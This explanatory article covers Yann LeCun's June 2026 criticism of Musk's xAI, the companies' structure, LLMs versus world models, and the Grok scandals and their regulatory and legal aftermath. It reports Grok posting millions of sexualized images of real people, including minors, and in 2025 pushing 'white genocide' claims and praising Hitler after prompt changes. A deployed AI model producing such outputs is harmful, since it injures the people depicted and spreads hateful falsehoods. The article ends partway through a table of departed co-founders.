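# Elon Musk and Yann LeCun: the June 2026 criticism of xAI and their earlier disputes

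## The two men and their companies

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks that present-day artificial intelligence is built on. Elon Musk heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and founded xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. The two have argued in public for years, mostly on Musk's social network X, about how AI works, how fast it will advance and how Musk conducts himself. On 18 June 2026 LeCun told the broadcaster CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure", and the press began covering their quarrel again. Each man has money and reputation tied to a different approach to AI. xAI had become part of SpaceX four months before the interview, and it took a new name a few weeks afterwards.

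### Yann LeCun

LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, trained as an electrical engineer and finished a doctorate in computer science in 1987. He studied neural networks, which most researchers then thought impractical. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements, and each connection between them has a number called a weight. To teach a network to tell cats from dogs, programmers show it many labeled pictures instead of writing rules, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network labels the pictures correctly, as the Association for Computing Machinery explained when it honored this work (ACM, 2019). LeCun proposed an early version of the usual method, backpropagation, which works backward through the layers from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed to it.

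After a year with the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. There he developed the convolutional network, or ConvNet, a neural network for processing images. A ConvNet passes the same small filter over every part of a picture, so a filter that responds to a vertical stroke, for example, can detect one in any position. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes. Reusing the filter means the network has far fewer weights to learn than one with separate connections for every pixel. LeCun was the first to train such a network on images of handwritten digits. NCR put his system into bank machines in the mid-1990s, and at one point it read 10% to 20% of all checks in the United States, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). ACM also listed autonomous driving, Tesla's field, among the later uses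 of ConvNets.

LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, which ACM announced in March 2019. Journalists often call the three the "godfathers" of AI, and Techzine attributed LeCun's title mostly to his work on ConvNets. The award is good evidence of his authority on neural networks but has less bearing on whether he can judge a rival company's prospects. The work ACM cited also largely predates the chatbots he now criticizes.

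LeCun has taught at New York University since 2003. In December 2013 he also joined Facebook, now Meta, to found its research laboratory, FAIR. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he directed FAIR for five years and then served as Meta's chief AI scientist for seven.

His position there weakened in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 model had fallen short of expectations, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, shifted the company's focus to releasing AI products quickly. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labeling firm Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, named for AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 positions from its AI division.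 Smith interpreted LeCun's planned departure as a sign of a basic disagreement about how to reach human-level AI, which is consistent with LeCun's public doubts about Meta's chosen technology.

On 19 November 2025 LeCun confirmed on Facebook that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. In the post, which Channels TV (2025) quoted, he wrote that he was starting a company to continue the research program he called Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. He said Meta would be a partner of the new company.

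That venture is AMI Labs, based in Paris, with further offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. LeCun is its chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, an experienced founder of AI companies, is its chief executive. On 10 March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. The company was less than three months old, as Bloomberg noted in *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, or roughly $4.5 billion with it. The newsletter Data Phoenix called this Europe's largest seed round, meaning a company's first substantial outside funding. The backers included the chipmaker Nvidia, Samsung and the investment office of Jeff Bezos. AMI Labs said the money would support long-term research in its announcement, which one of the lead investors published as *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI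 Revolution* (2026). The valuation therefore reflects investors' hopes for LeCun's ideas and is weak evidence of whether they work.

### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk has been a founder, owner and financier in AI, while LeCun has been a researcher. Musk started SpaceX in 2002 and has led Tesla, which develops self-driving software, since 2008. He co-founded OpenAI, at first a non-profit laboratory, in 2015 and left its board in 2018, more than four years before it released ChatGPT. He bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X in 2023.

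Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and the other frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* that nine of his eleven co-founders had left by the middle of March 2026. The company's main product is Grok, which is both a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. People can use the chatbot inside X. xAI also built Colossus, a group of very large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, that train and run AI models. It now rents part of their computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

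In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX described the social network X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products, meaning that X brings users to Grok and supplies it with a constant stream of new text.

### How xAI, Grok, X and SpaceX fit together

Musk combined these companies in two steps. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which brought Grok and X into the same company as the satellite internet service Starlink. Musk said the purpose of the second deal was to build "orbital data centers", satellites that would carry AI chips and run on solar power. SpaceX expects to start launching them in 2028 at the earliest.

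xAI's name changed later than its ownership. In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New 'SpaceXAI' Brand* (2026). The xAI account on X made the name SpaceXAI official in early July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. When LeCun spoke in June, people still called the business xAI.

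The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Some reports mistakenly gave the combined $1.25 trillion as the value of xAI alone. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the $250 billion was not a price negotiated between independent parties. It was still about 55 times what AMI Labs was worth after its funding round a month later.

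SpaceX then listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026, six days before LeCun's interview. It raised about $75 billion, the most ever in a first share sale, by selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the price rose 19% that day to close at $160.95. The gain made Musk the first person with a fortune of more than a trillion dollars. Bloomberg put the company's market value at around $2.2 trillion in *What to Know About SpaceX's Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). The listing's success is weak evidence about xAI in either direction, because nobody can buy shares in xAI alone and buyers of SpaceX stock were paying for rockets and satellites as well as Grok.

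SpaceX reports results for an "AI segment", which it defines as its AI computing capacity, Grok and X together. The segment includes revenue from advertising on X, Grok subscriptions and data center rentals, so its results don't show how much Grok alone makes or loses.

Musk controls SpaceX. The company has two main classes of stock, and most of his shares are in the class that carries ten votes each. Before the listing, SpaceX estimated that he would have about 82.4% of the votes afterward, enough to choose the board. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Because he has so much control, criticism of how xAI is managed is hard to separate from criticism of Musk.

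### Language models and world models

Grok, like ChatGPT and Claude, is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the text so far is "The cup slid off the table and", it might give "fell" and "shattered" high probabilities and "sang" a tiny one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building an answer one token at a time.

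During training, the model processes an enormous amount of existing text. At each point, the learning algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a computer can check. Many current models also accept images, but text prediction remains their foundation.

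A world model predicts how a situation will change. If the same cup is in front of a robot with a camera, the model receives a description of the scene and a possible action, such as pushing the cup ten centimeters to the left. It then outputs a description of the resulting scene, in which the cup is on the floor. The robot's software can try several actions in the model before the arm moves. It scores each predicted outcome against the goal (the cup on the shelf, unbroken) and carries out the action with the best score. For a longer task, it feeds each predicted scene back into the model with the next action, which lets it compare whole sequences of actions.

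LeCun's design for such systems is called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Much of the work of forecasting every pixel of a video would go into details that nobody could foresee, such as exactly how a falling cup will shatter. JEPA instead converts each view of the scene into a compact numerical summary, called an embedding, and predicts the later summary from the earlier one. Training should keep what is predictable and important in the summary, such as the fact that the cup is falling, and drop the rest.

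LeCun argues that LLMs will never reach human-level reasoning and planning, in Smith's paraphrase. Part of his argument is that LLMs learn from text, which records only a fraction of what a person or an animal learns by watching and handling things. According to Fortune (2025), AMI Labs wants to build systems that observe and interact with the physical world, with possible uses in robotics, transportation and health care. The other part is that an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task for a user, has to predict what each step will lead to. LeCun thinks a system that produces likely text cannot do this reliably, and that without world models "we're not going to have generalized reliable agentic systems", as quoted in The Next Web's *The 'godfather of AI' called xAI a failure*.

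A good counterargument is that a network cannot predict text well without learning a great deal about the things the text describes. Knowing that cups break, for example, helps it continue the sentence about the cup. On this view, an LLM already has a partial world model, learned from text, and the open question is how far more data and training can extend it. Companies also sell working agents built on LLMs, mainly for programming. So the disagreement depends on what "generalized" and "reliable" mean, and there is no agreed measure of either. The answer may also differ by field. In programming, most of what an agent needs to know is text, and the agent can run the code to see whether it works. LeCun's case looks stronger for robots, since a robot that drops a cup cannot try again.

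LeCun's alternative, world models, is still largely a plan, and he has said it may take about a decade to mature. He also has a financial interest in the argument, as The Next Web pointed out, since AMI Labs raised its billion dollars on the premise that LLMs are a dead end. Musk has the opposite interest. SpaceX's prospectus defines a large language model as one designed for "advanced reasoning", whereas LeCun expects such models to fall short of human-level reasoning.

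## June 2026: what LeCun said and whether Musk replied

CNBC interviewed LeCun on Thursday 18 June 2026, during the first full week of trading in SpaceX's shares. He discussed the finances of the whole AI industry as well as Musk's company, but other outlets quoting the interview over the next two days focused on the phrase "kind of a failure". Several headlines left out "kind of". The articles all rely on that one interview, so the number of headlines adds no weight to what he said.

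### The case against xAI

LeCun began by calling xAI "kind of a failure" because of what had happened to its founders. The Next Web quoted him as saying the founding team "has left, or was fired", which suggests he wasn't sure how the departures had come about. eWeek's *Godfather of AI Says Musk's xAI Is a 'Failure'* (2026) and TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) left out that uncertainty and said only that the founders had departed. All eleven of Musk's co-founders had indeed gone by then. According to Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a 'Failure'*, Musk reportedly forced out the last of them, Ross Nordeen, who abruptly lost his access to xAI's systems and his place in the company group chat.

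LeCun also said Musk would find it "very, very difficult" to hire top AI researchers for xAI because he had "not behaved in sort of very good ways" toward the previous team. None of the outlets quoted him giving an example of this behavior or naming anyone who had turned xAI down. Gizmodo noted that the departing founders had said little in public, and its writer guessed that LeCun was generalizing from his own unpleasant exchanges with Musk. But LeCun may know more than he said, because leading AI researchers are a fairly small group and he had spent twelve years at Meta working with and recruiting them.

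Even if LeCun is right about the founders, the prediction about hiring doesn't necessarily follow. Founders leave companies for many reasons, including to start another one, and high pay can make up for a difficult boss. A rich company can also gain many engineers at once by buying their employer. SpaceX was doing something like this with its $60 billion acquisition of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, which Techzine covered separately.

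LeCun saw the data centers in Memphis as another sign of weakness. He said Musk had built "huge infrastructure" there and was renting it to other companies because "that's the only way he can recoup the cost". SpaceX does rent out capacity, and Google alone pays it around $920 million a month under a deal that Techzine reported runs to 2029. But a tenant paying that much shows that the data centers are worth having, and a company might rent out computers simply because the rent exceeds what it could earn by using them. The rentals are a sign of failure only on the assumption that xAI would use the capacity itself if it had enough researchers and customers, which LeCun takes for granted when he calls renting the "only way" to recoup the cost.

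LeCun summed up by saying "I'm not very positive about the prospect of xAI". When the interviewer asked whether he thought the company could compete at the frontier of AI, he replied "No, I don't", according to eWeek. The frontier companies he had in mind were OpenAI and Anthropic.

LeCun argued that the loss of its founders had damaged xAI's reputation among researchers, and that this left it unable to build models as good as those of the two leaders. He was judging xAI by its staff. The quotations in eWeek, Gizmodo and The Next Web don't cover Grok's performance, usage or revenue, and someone judging by those measures could reach a different verdict. His forecast also had no date or test. If a future version of Grok briefly led the rankings, he could still say that xAI wasn't really competing, and his supporters could cite any later setback as confirmation. LeCun has often criticized Musk's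 predictions, and it is fair to expect the same precision from both men.

Published versions of LeCun's remark differ slightly in wording but not in meaning. Gizmodo quotes him as saying "He's got this huge infrastructure", while eWeek has "xAI has huge infrastructure". TechSpot and The Next Web put only "huge infrastructure" in quotation marks. eWeek's wording is probably less reliable, because it appears to turn a reporter's paraphrase into a direct quotation.

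### SpaceX, Tesla and the bubble

After discussing xAI, LeCun was more positive about Musk's other companies. He praised SpaceX as doing excellent work, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI教父”杨立昆锐评马斯克* (2026). He said he owned a Tesla and joked that its driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, was not really full self-driving, though he found it useful. He and Musk had argued before about Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars.

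Gizmodo, eWeek, The Next Web and Techzine all left out LeCun's praise of SpaceX. The praise counts against the idea that he simply dislikes whatever Musk does, since he judged the companies separately and rated one of them highly. It is also slightly at odds with his calling xAI a failure, because xAI had been a division of SpaceX since February. Presumably he was thinking of the rockets and satellites when he praised SpaceX.

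LeCun warned of a bubble across the entire AI industry. He said that AI companies were charging more and that the cost of running their services was falling, "but not nearly fast enough", so investors were paying for most people's use. Unless the companies raised prices or cut costs, there would be "a big bubble explosion". The Wallstreetcn journalist 卜 reported in *AI教父”最新警告* that LeCun accepted that LLMs were useful for programming and mathematics, but thought that running them at this level cost far more than users would pay. Gizmodo's writer found this plausible but recalled that Uber had relied on investors' money for years, until it had priced out competitors and could charge more.

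### Whether Musk replied

Directly under its headline, Gizmodo printed a dark joke by the writer about Grok's record of harmful outputs, written as a reply from Musk: "Oh yeah? Could a failure of an AI company do this?" A stage direction follows, in which he produces an infinite amount of child sexual abuse material. The article gives no source for the quote, never returns to it and reports no response from Musk.

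Anyone who reads the whole piece will understand this, but news apps and search pages often show only a headline and the line below it. A reader there would see that LeCun had reignited a feud, then "Musk" and a colon, and could easily mistake what followed for a real reply from Musk.

xAI and SpaceX did not comment, according to The Next Web, which didn't specify whether it had approached them itself. Press offices often ignore a critic, so their silence is no sign that the companies agreed with him. It also reveals little about Musk, who usually answers people from his own account on X.

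Some of the coverage included an insult from Musk that predated the interview, that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time". eWeek took the phrase from CNBC's report and wrote that Musk had "previously" made the accusation. The Next Web used it to illustrate how long the two had been feuding. Neither gave a date or explained what Musk had been responding to, and the original occasion remains untraced. Musk might have been dismissing LeCun's doubts about LLMs, a particular forecast, or his work in general, and judging the insult would require different evidence in each case. The phrase's appearance in two outlets doesn't settle this, since eWeek credited CNBC and The Next Web was writing about the same CNBC interview.

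Musk's latest known dated remark about LeCun's views before the interview is from December 2025. LeCun had dismissed "general intelligence" as an illusion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had contradicted him. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that Musk shared Hassabis's rebuttal on X and wrote "Demis is right". Musk did not address LeCun directly.

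As of early December 2026, no post or statement in which Musk answers the June remarks has come to light, though one may exist. A comment as short as "Demis is right" under another user's post could have gone unreported, or Musk could have deleted it. The Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that the two men clashed again in November on a different subject. Musk had claimed that superintelligence had arrived, and LeCun mocked the claim by pointing out that there were still no fully self-driving cars.

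### How the press framed the interview

Gizmodo and eWeek both wrote that LeCun's comments had reignited the feud, but it would be plainer to say that he renewed his criticism of Musk. "Reignited" was accurate on 18 June in the sense that one person had started criticizing the other again. Most readers probably take it to mean that both men were trading insults again, but neither outlet had a reply from Musk. The word also suggests that the quarrel had died down, though Musk's last known swipe was only six months earlier.

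eWeek opened with "Old feud, fresh insult" and placed Musk's undated accusation a few lines below LeCun's new remarks. The word "previously" keeps the passage accurate, but the arrangement gives a one-sided event the shape of a dialogue. Gizmodo went further by making up the missing half. It also recalled an argument from 2024 in which, by its account, Musk "basically" asked who LeCun was. 金融界 was closer to the substance of the old dispute when it wrote that Musk had questioned the standard of LeCun's research, which is a different insult from never having heard of him.

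Techzine's opening presented the interview as an unusually blunt assessment of a competitor rather than as part of a feud, and mentioned only briefly that the two men had often been at odds. It wrote of Musk's "purportedly" bad behavior, a sensible hedge given how little evidence LeCun had offered. It was less careful about the data centers, stating as fact LeCun's interpretation that xAI now rents out computing capacity rather than becoming a leading developer of models. The Next Web wrote that LeCun "has a point on the infrastructure" and cited the rental income, which shows that the rentals exist and are large but not that xAI had no other way to recover its costs.

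The outlets also differed in what they told readers about LeCun. Gizmodo said he was in a "sweet spot" and free to speak his mind because he was respected in his field, independent of the big laboratories and running a project so new that nobody expected much of it. eWeek explained his belief in world models without mentioning that he had founded a company to build them. The Next Web noted in its headline that he was "also selling the alternative".

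### LeCun's interest in the argument

The Next Web argued that LeCun's dismissal of xAI and his warning of a bubble both served as a pitch for AMI Labs. It added that this did not make him wrong, but called him "the least disinterested person to say it".

The criticism fits the bubble warning well. If investors lost confidence in companies that sell LLMs, some might look for an alternative, and LeCun has one to offer. But his argument for the warning is about prices and costs, and anyone can check it as the companies publish their accounts.

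LeCun's business interest is a weaker reason to doubt his criticism of xAI than his criticism of LLMs in general. He ranked xAI below OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the same kind of technology. If LLMs are a dead end, all three companies have the same problem, so his theory doesn't explain why he singled out Musk's. An OpenAI executive would have gained more from the same remark, because a customer who gives up on Grok might switch to ChatGPT, whereas AMI Labs has no chatbot to sell. "Least disinterested" is therefore too strong. His history of quarrels with Musk is at least as good a reason to treat his remarks about xAI with caution as his business is.

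LeCun's claim about hiring deserves the most caution. AMI Labs also needs good AI researchers and benefits if some of them decide against working for Musk. A public warning from a Turing Award winner might even help cause the shortage he described. He also gave less evidence for this claim than for the others in the interview, so readers have to rely mainly on his word. The founders' departures and the rental of the data centers are matters of record, so his interest in hiring is no reason to doubt them.

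Musk's "out of touch" remark should get the same treatment, because he sells Grok and has an interest in portraying a prominent critic of LLMs as behind the times. He also gives no reasons in the quoted remark. His admission in March 2026 that xAI "wasn't built right", which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, carries more weight because it went against his interest. But he was admitting a fault in how he had set up the company, which is a narrower claim than LeCun's verdict that it had failed.

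## The Grok controversies behind Gizmodo's joke

To understand Gizmodo's joke, readers need to remember the Grok controversy of the previous winter. Starting in late December 2025, X users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including some minors, into sexualized pictures. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and the British and European ones were still undecided in late 2026. Grok's text output had also caused two scandals in 2025.

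### How the images spread

Grok has its own account on X. Users could ask it to alter somebody's photo, and it would post the result publicly. Software for making such pictures already existed, but users had to seek it out, and it was not part of a large social network. Imran Ahmed, head of the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, made this point to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the fullest press account of the episode.

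The practice began before Musk drew attention to it. The research group AI Forensics collected more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). On 31 December Musk shared two similar Grok pictures, one of them showing himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

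Conger and colleagues date the surge of interest to Musk's posts. The timing fits, but daily counts can't separate the effect of his posts from that of other users copying one another. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history.

### Estimates of the scale

The two most detailed estimates cover nearly the same days. Conger and colleagues, writing for *The New York Times*, analyzed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to find pictures containing women and a second to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women, and called this estimate conservative.

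The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a period of about eleven days beginning on 29 December. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period would be sexualized. The Center's percentage is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women.

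The figure for children is based on far fewer cases. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which scales up to just over 23,000. Because of chance alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the Center classified every picture correctly. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle later wrote that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This treats an estimate as a minimum. It also describes all the images as child sexual abuse, although the Center counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, and not every such picture meets the legal definition of abuse material.

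AI Forensics reported that 2% of the images in its sample showed people who looked 18 or younger. This is four times the Center's rate for children, but the figures are not directly comparable because the 2% includes people who looked 18, which is adult age, and is not limited to sexualized images. AI Forensics also used an AI model to estimate ages from faces and bodies, which is hard to do accurately for people near 18.

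Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Her count supports the general scale of the *Times* estimate, which equals about 8,300 an hour, and the Center's, which equals about 11,400. The Center is not neutral, because Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, in a case that a court dismissed. But the *Times* also reached a figure in the millions, using its own sample and a narrower category.

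The number of people affected is unknown, though it was certainly large. These totals are counts of pictures, and one person could appear in many of them. The *Times* and the Center classified pictures by what they showed, which doesn't establish whether a picture was of a real person or whether that person had agreed to it. Conger and colleagues found both celebrities and ordinary users of X among the people affected.

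### Restrictions and Musk's response

X first put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk likewise promised "consequences" for people who made illegal content with the tool, CalMatters (2026) reported. Punishing users is reasonable, but it comes after the harm, and it left in place a program that was making thousands of these pictures an hour.

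On 8 January X limited image-making with Grok's account to paying customers, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. About a week later it announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule didn't cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

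Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*, and accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. That argument has some force against laws on hateful or extremist posts, where people disagree about what should be illegal, but it is much weaker here. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, so the company and its critics agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether X had enforced it.

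In mid-January Musk wrote on X that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The Center's findings do not directly contradict him, since its category included children wearing some clothing. But his denial was narrower than the accusation and did not address the larger number of pictures of adults.

The problem continued after the January measures. On 12 June, six days before LeCun's interview, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform. Gizmodo's writer was joking about something that had been in the news that month.

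### Investigations in Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The Act requires sites where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps against it. On 15 January, Ofcom welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open to find out "what went wrong" (Ofcom, 2026).

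By October, Ofcom had narrowed the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault that Ofcom said had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken those rules. The rest of the case concerns illegal content, including intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so it still covers the main allegations in the Grok scandal.

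Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding when it last updated the case on 14 October, but promised more news before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have a site blocked in Britain. But the investigation concerns X, and in February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act's coverage of AI chatbots is limited. A ruling against X might therefore have little effect on what people make privately in the Grok app.

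Press coverage of the October update also cited a Reuters test in which Grok made sexualized pictures even after users said the people shown had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned the test but did not say when it took place, so the test is poor evidence of how Grok behaved in October. The article also reported that Ofcom had disclosed further restrictions on the chatbot.

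In July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI itself to build permanent safeguards into Grok, after it had been used to make sexualized images of her, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). If she wins, the order could cover the part of the problem that Ofcom's case may miss. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation early in the year, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

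The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X did this properly for Grok and whether X sent it a risk report before adding Grok's functions to the site. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok as a risk in any of the three annual risk reports X had published. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

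Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as still undecided on 3 December 2026. Reports sometimes confuse it with the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, before the image scandal, over matters such as X's blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. A new EU ban on AI tools for "nudifying" people took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. She questioned whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one.

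### The United States and other countries

California was the first American state to take official steps. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in mid-January and on 16 January sent xAI a letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation and distribution of the images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). No California lawsuit against xAI over the images is known as of early December, and the investigation may still be open.

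On 23 November, the Democratic attorneys general of two other states, Virginia and Oregon, sued several of Musk's companies. The suits allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported. Oregon's suit relies on the state's consumer protection law. The company said it condemned such content and would pursue the people responsible, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026).

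That reply repeats X's January position that users are at fault. The states say the company designed the product this way, and if they can prove it, blaming users will be a much weaker defense. No court has tested the claim yet, because the states filed less than two weeks before this account ends.

Elsewhere, India sent X a formal notice, France pursued a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The French case may be the most serious for Musk personally. Vergnolle cites a March report in *Le Monde* that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. This is only a suspicion, and Bier's boast about record engagement shows that traffic rose, but not that anyone planned it.

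### The text episodes of 2025

Grok's earlier scandals were shorter and had different causes. On 14 May 2025, its account began bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are being systematically killed, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every question. The company promised to publish the prompts and monitor Grok around the clock, but it did not name the person or give a motive.

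On 8 July the account posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. xAI apologized four days later and blamed an update to the software around the model. It said that old instructions had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The European Commission asked X about Grok's posts in a request for information dated 19 September, according to IT-Online.

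xAI's two explanations are plausible, because a few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's behavior abruptly. But they point to different weaknesses. In May, on xAI's account, somebody got around the company's controls, while in July the company released the faulty update itself. The image scandal is harder to explain as an accident of either kind. It went on for days in full public view, and Musk joined in at the start.

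### How far the joke bears on LeCun's criticism

The scandal over Grok's images was serious, but LeCun's quoted criticism of xAI was about staff, hiring and costs. The Gizmodo writer linked the images to the word "failure".

Staffing is one possible link between the two. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If xAI was losing people and struggling to replace them, weak safeguards might have been one result, but the team could also have been small because managers didn't want a bigger one. LeCun was talking about top AI researchers, and a shortage of them would not have prevented xAI from hiring moderators or blocking a type of request, as X did within about two weeks once the pressure grew.

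The images might also have made recruitment harder, since some researchers would not want to be associated with such a product. That would support LeCun's forecast about hiring, though for a different reason than he gave. Confirming it would require evidence from people who turned down jobs at xAI.

The scandal also doesn't settle whether xAI failed in LeCun's sense. A company can build a capable model and release it with poor safeguards, and the surge in requests suggests the image tool was popular. Fines or court orders could eventually turn the safety failure into a financial one, but no regulator had penalized X over the images when LeCun spoke.

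LeCun may have criticized Grok's outputs on other occasions, and other writers may have made the same connection as Gizmodo. Any other criticism by LeCun would have to be judged by its own wording and date. It could show that he objected to Grok's outputs, but it would not add to the reasons he gave CNBC.

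## Is xAI a failure? LeCun's reasons tested

Readers can check most of what LeCun told CNBC about xAI against staff announcements, company filings and Musk's own posts. Much of this evidence appeared after the June interview. It helps establish whether he was right, but it would be unfair to blame him for not knowing it.

### The founders

Musk's eleven co-founders left xAI over nearly two years. Four had gone by January 2026, and the other seven left within seven weeks, starting one week after SpaceX bought the company. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) gives dates for the first six departures, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) covers the last two. Guodong Zhang announced his exit on 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

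| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left | Reported reason or destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Researcher, formerly at Google | February 2025 | Unclear |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Researcher, formerly at Microsoft | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | Unclear |
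| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Resigned, reportedly amid tension over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen | Head of the Macrohard agent project | February or March 2026 | Unclear |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | February or March 2026 | Unclear |
| Guodong Zhang | Image generation | 12 March 2026 | Unclear |
| Manuel Kroiss | Head of pretraining | March 2026 | Unclear |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 | Reportedly forced out |

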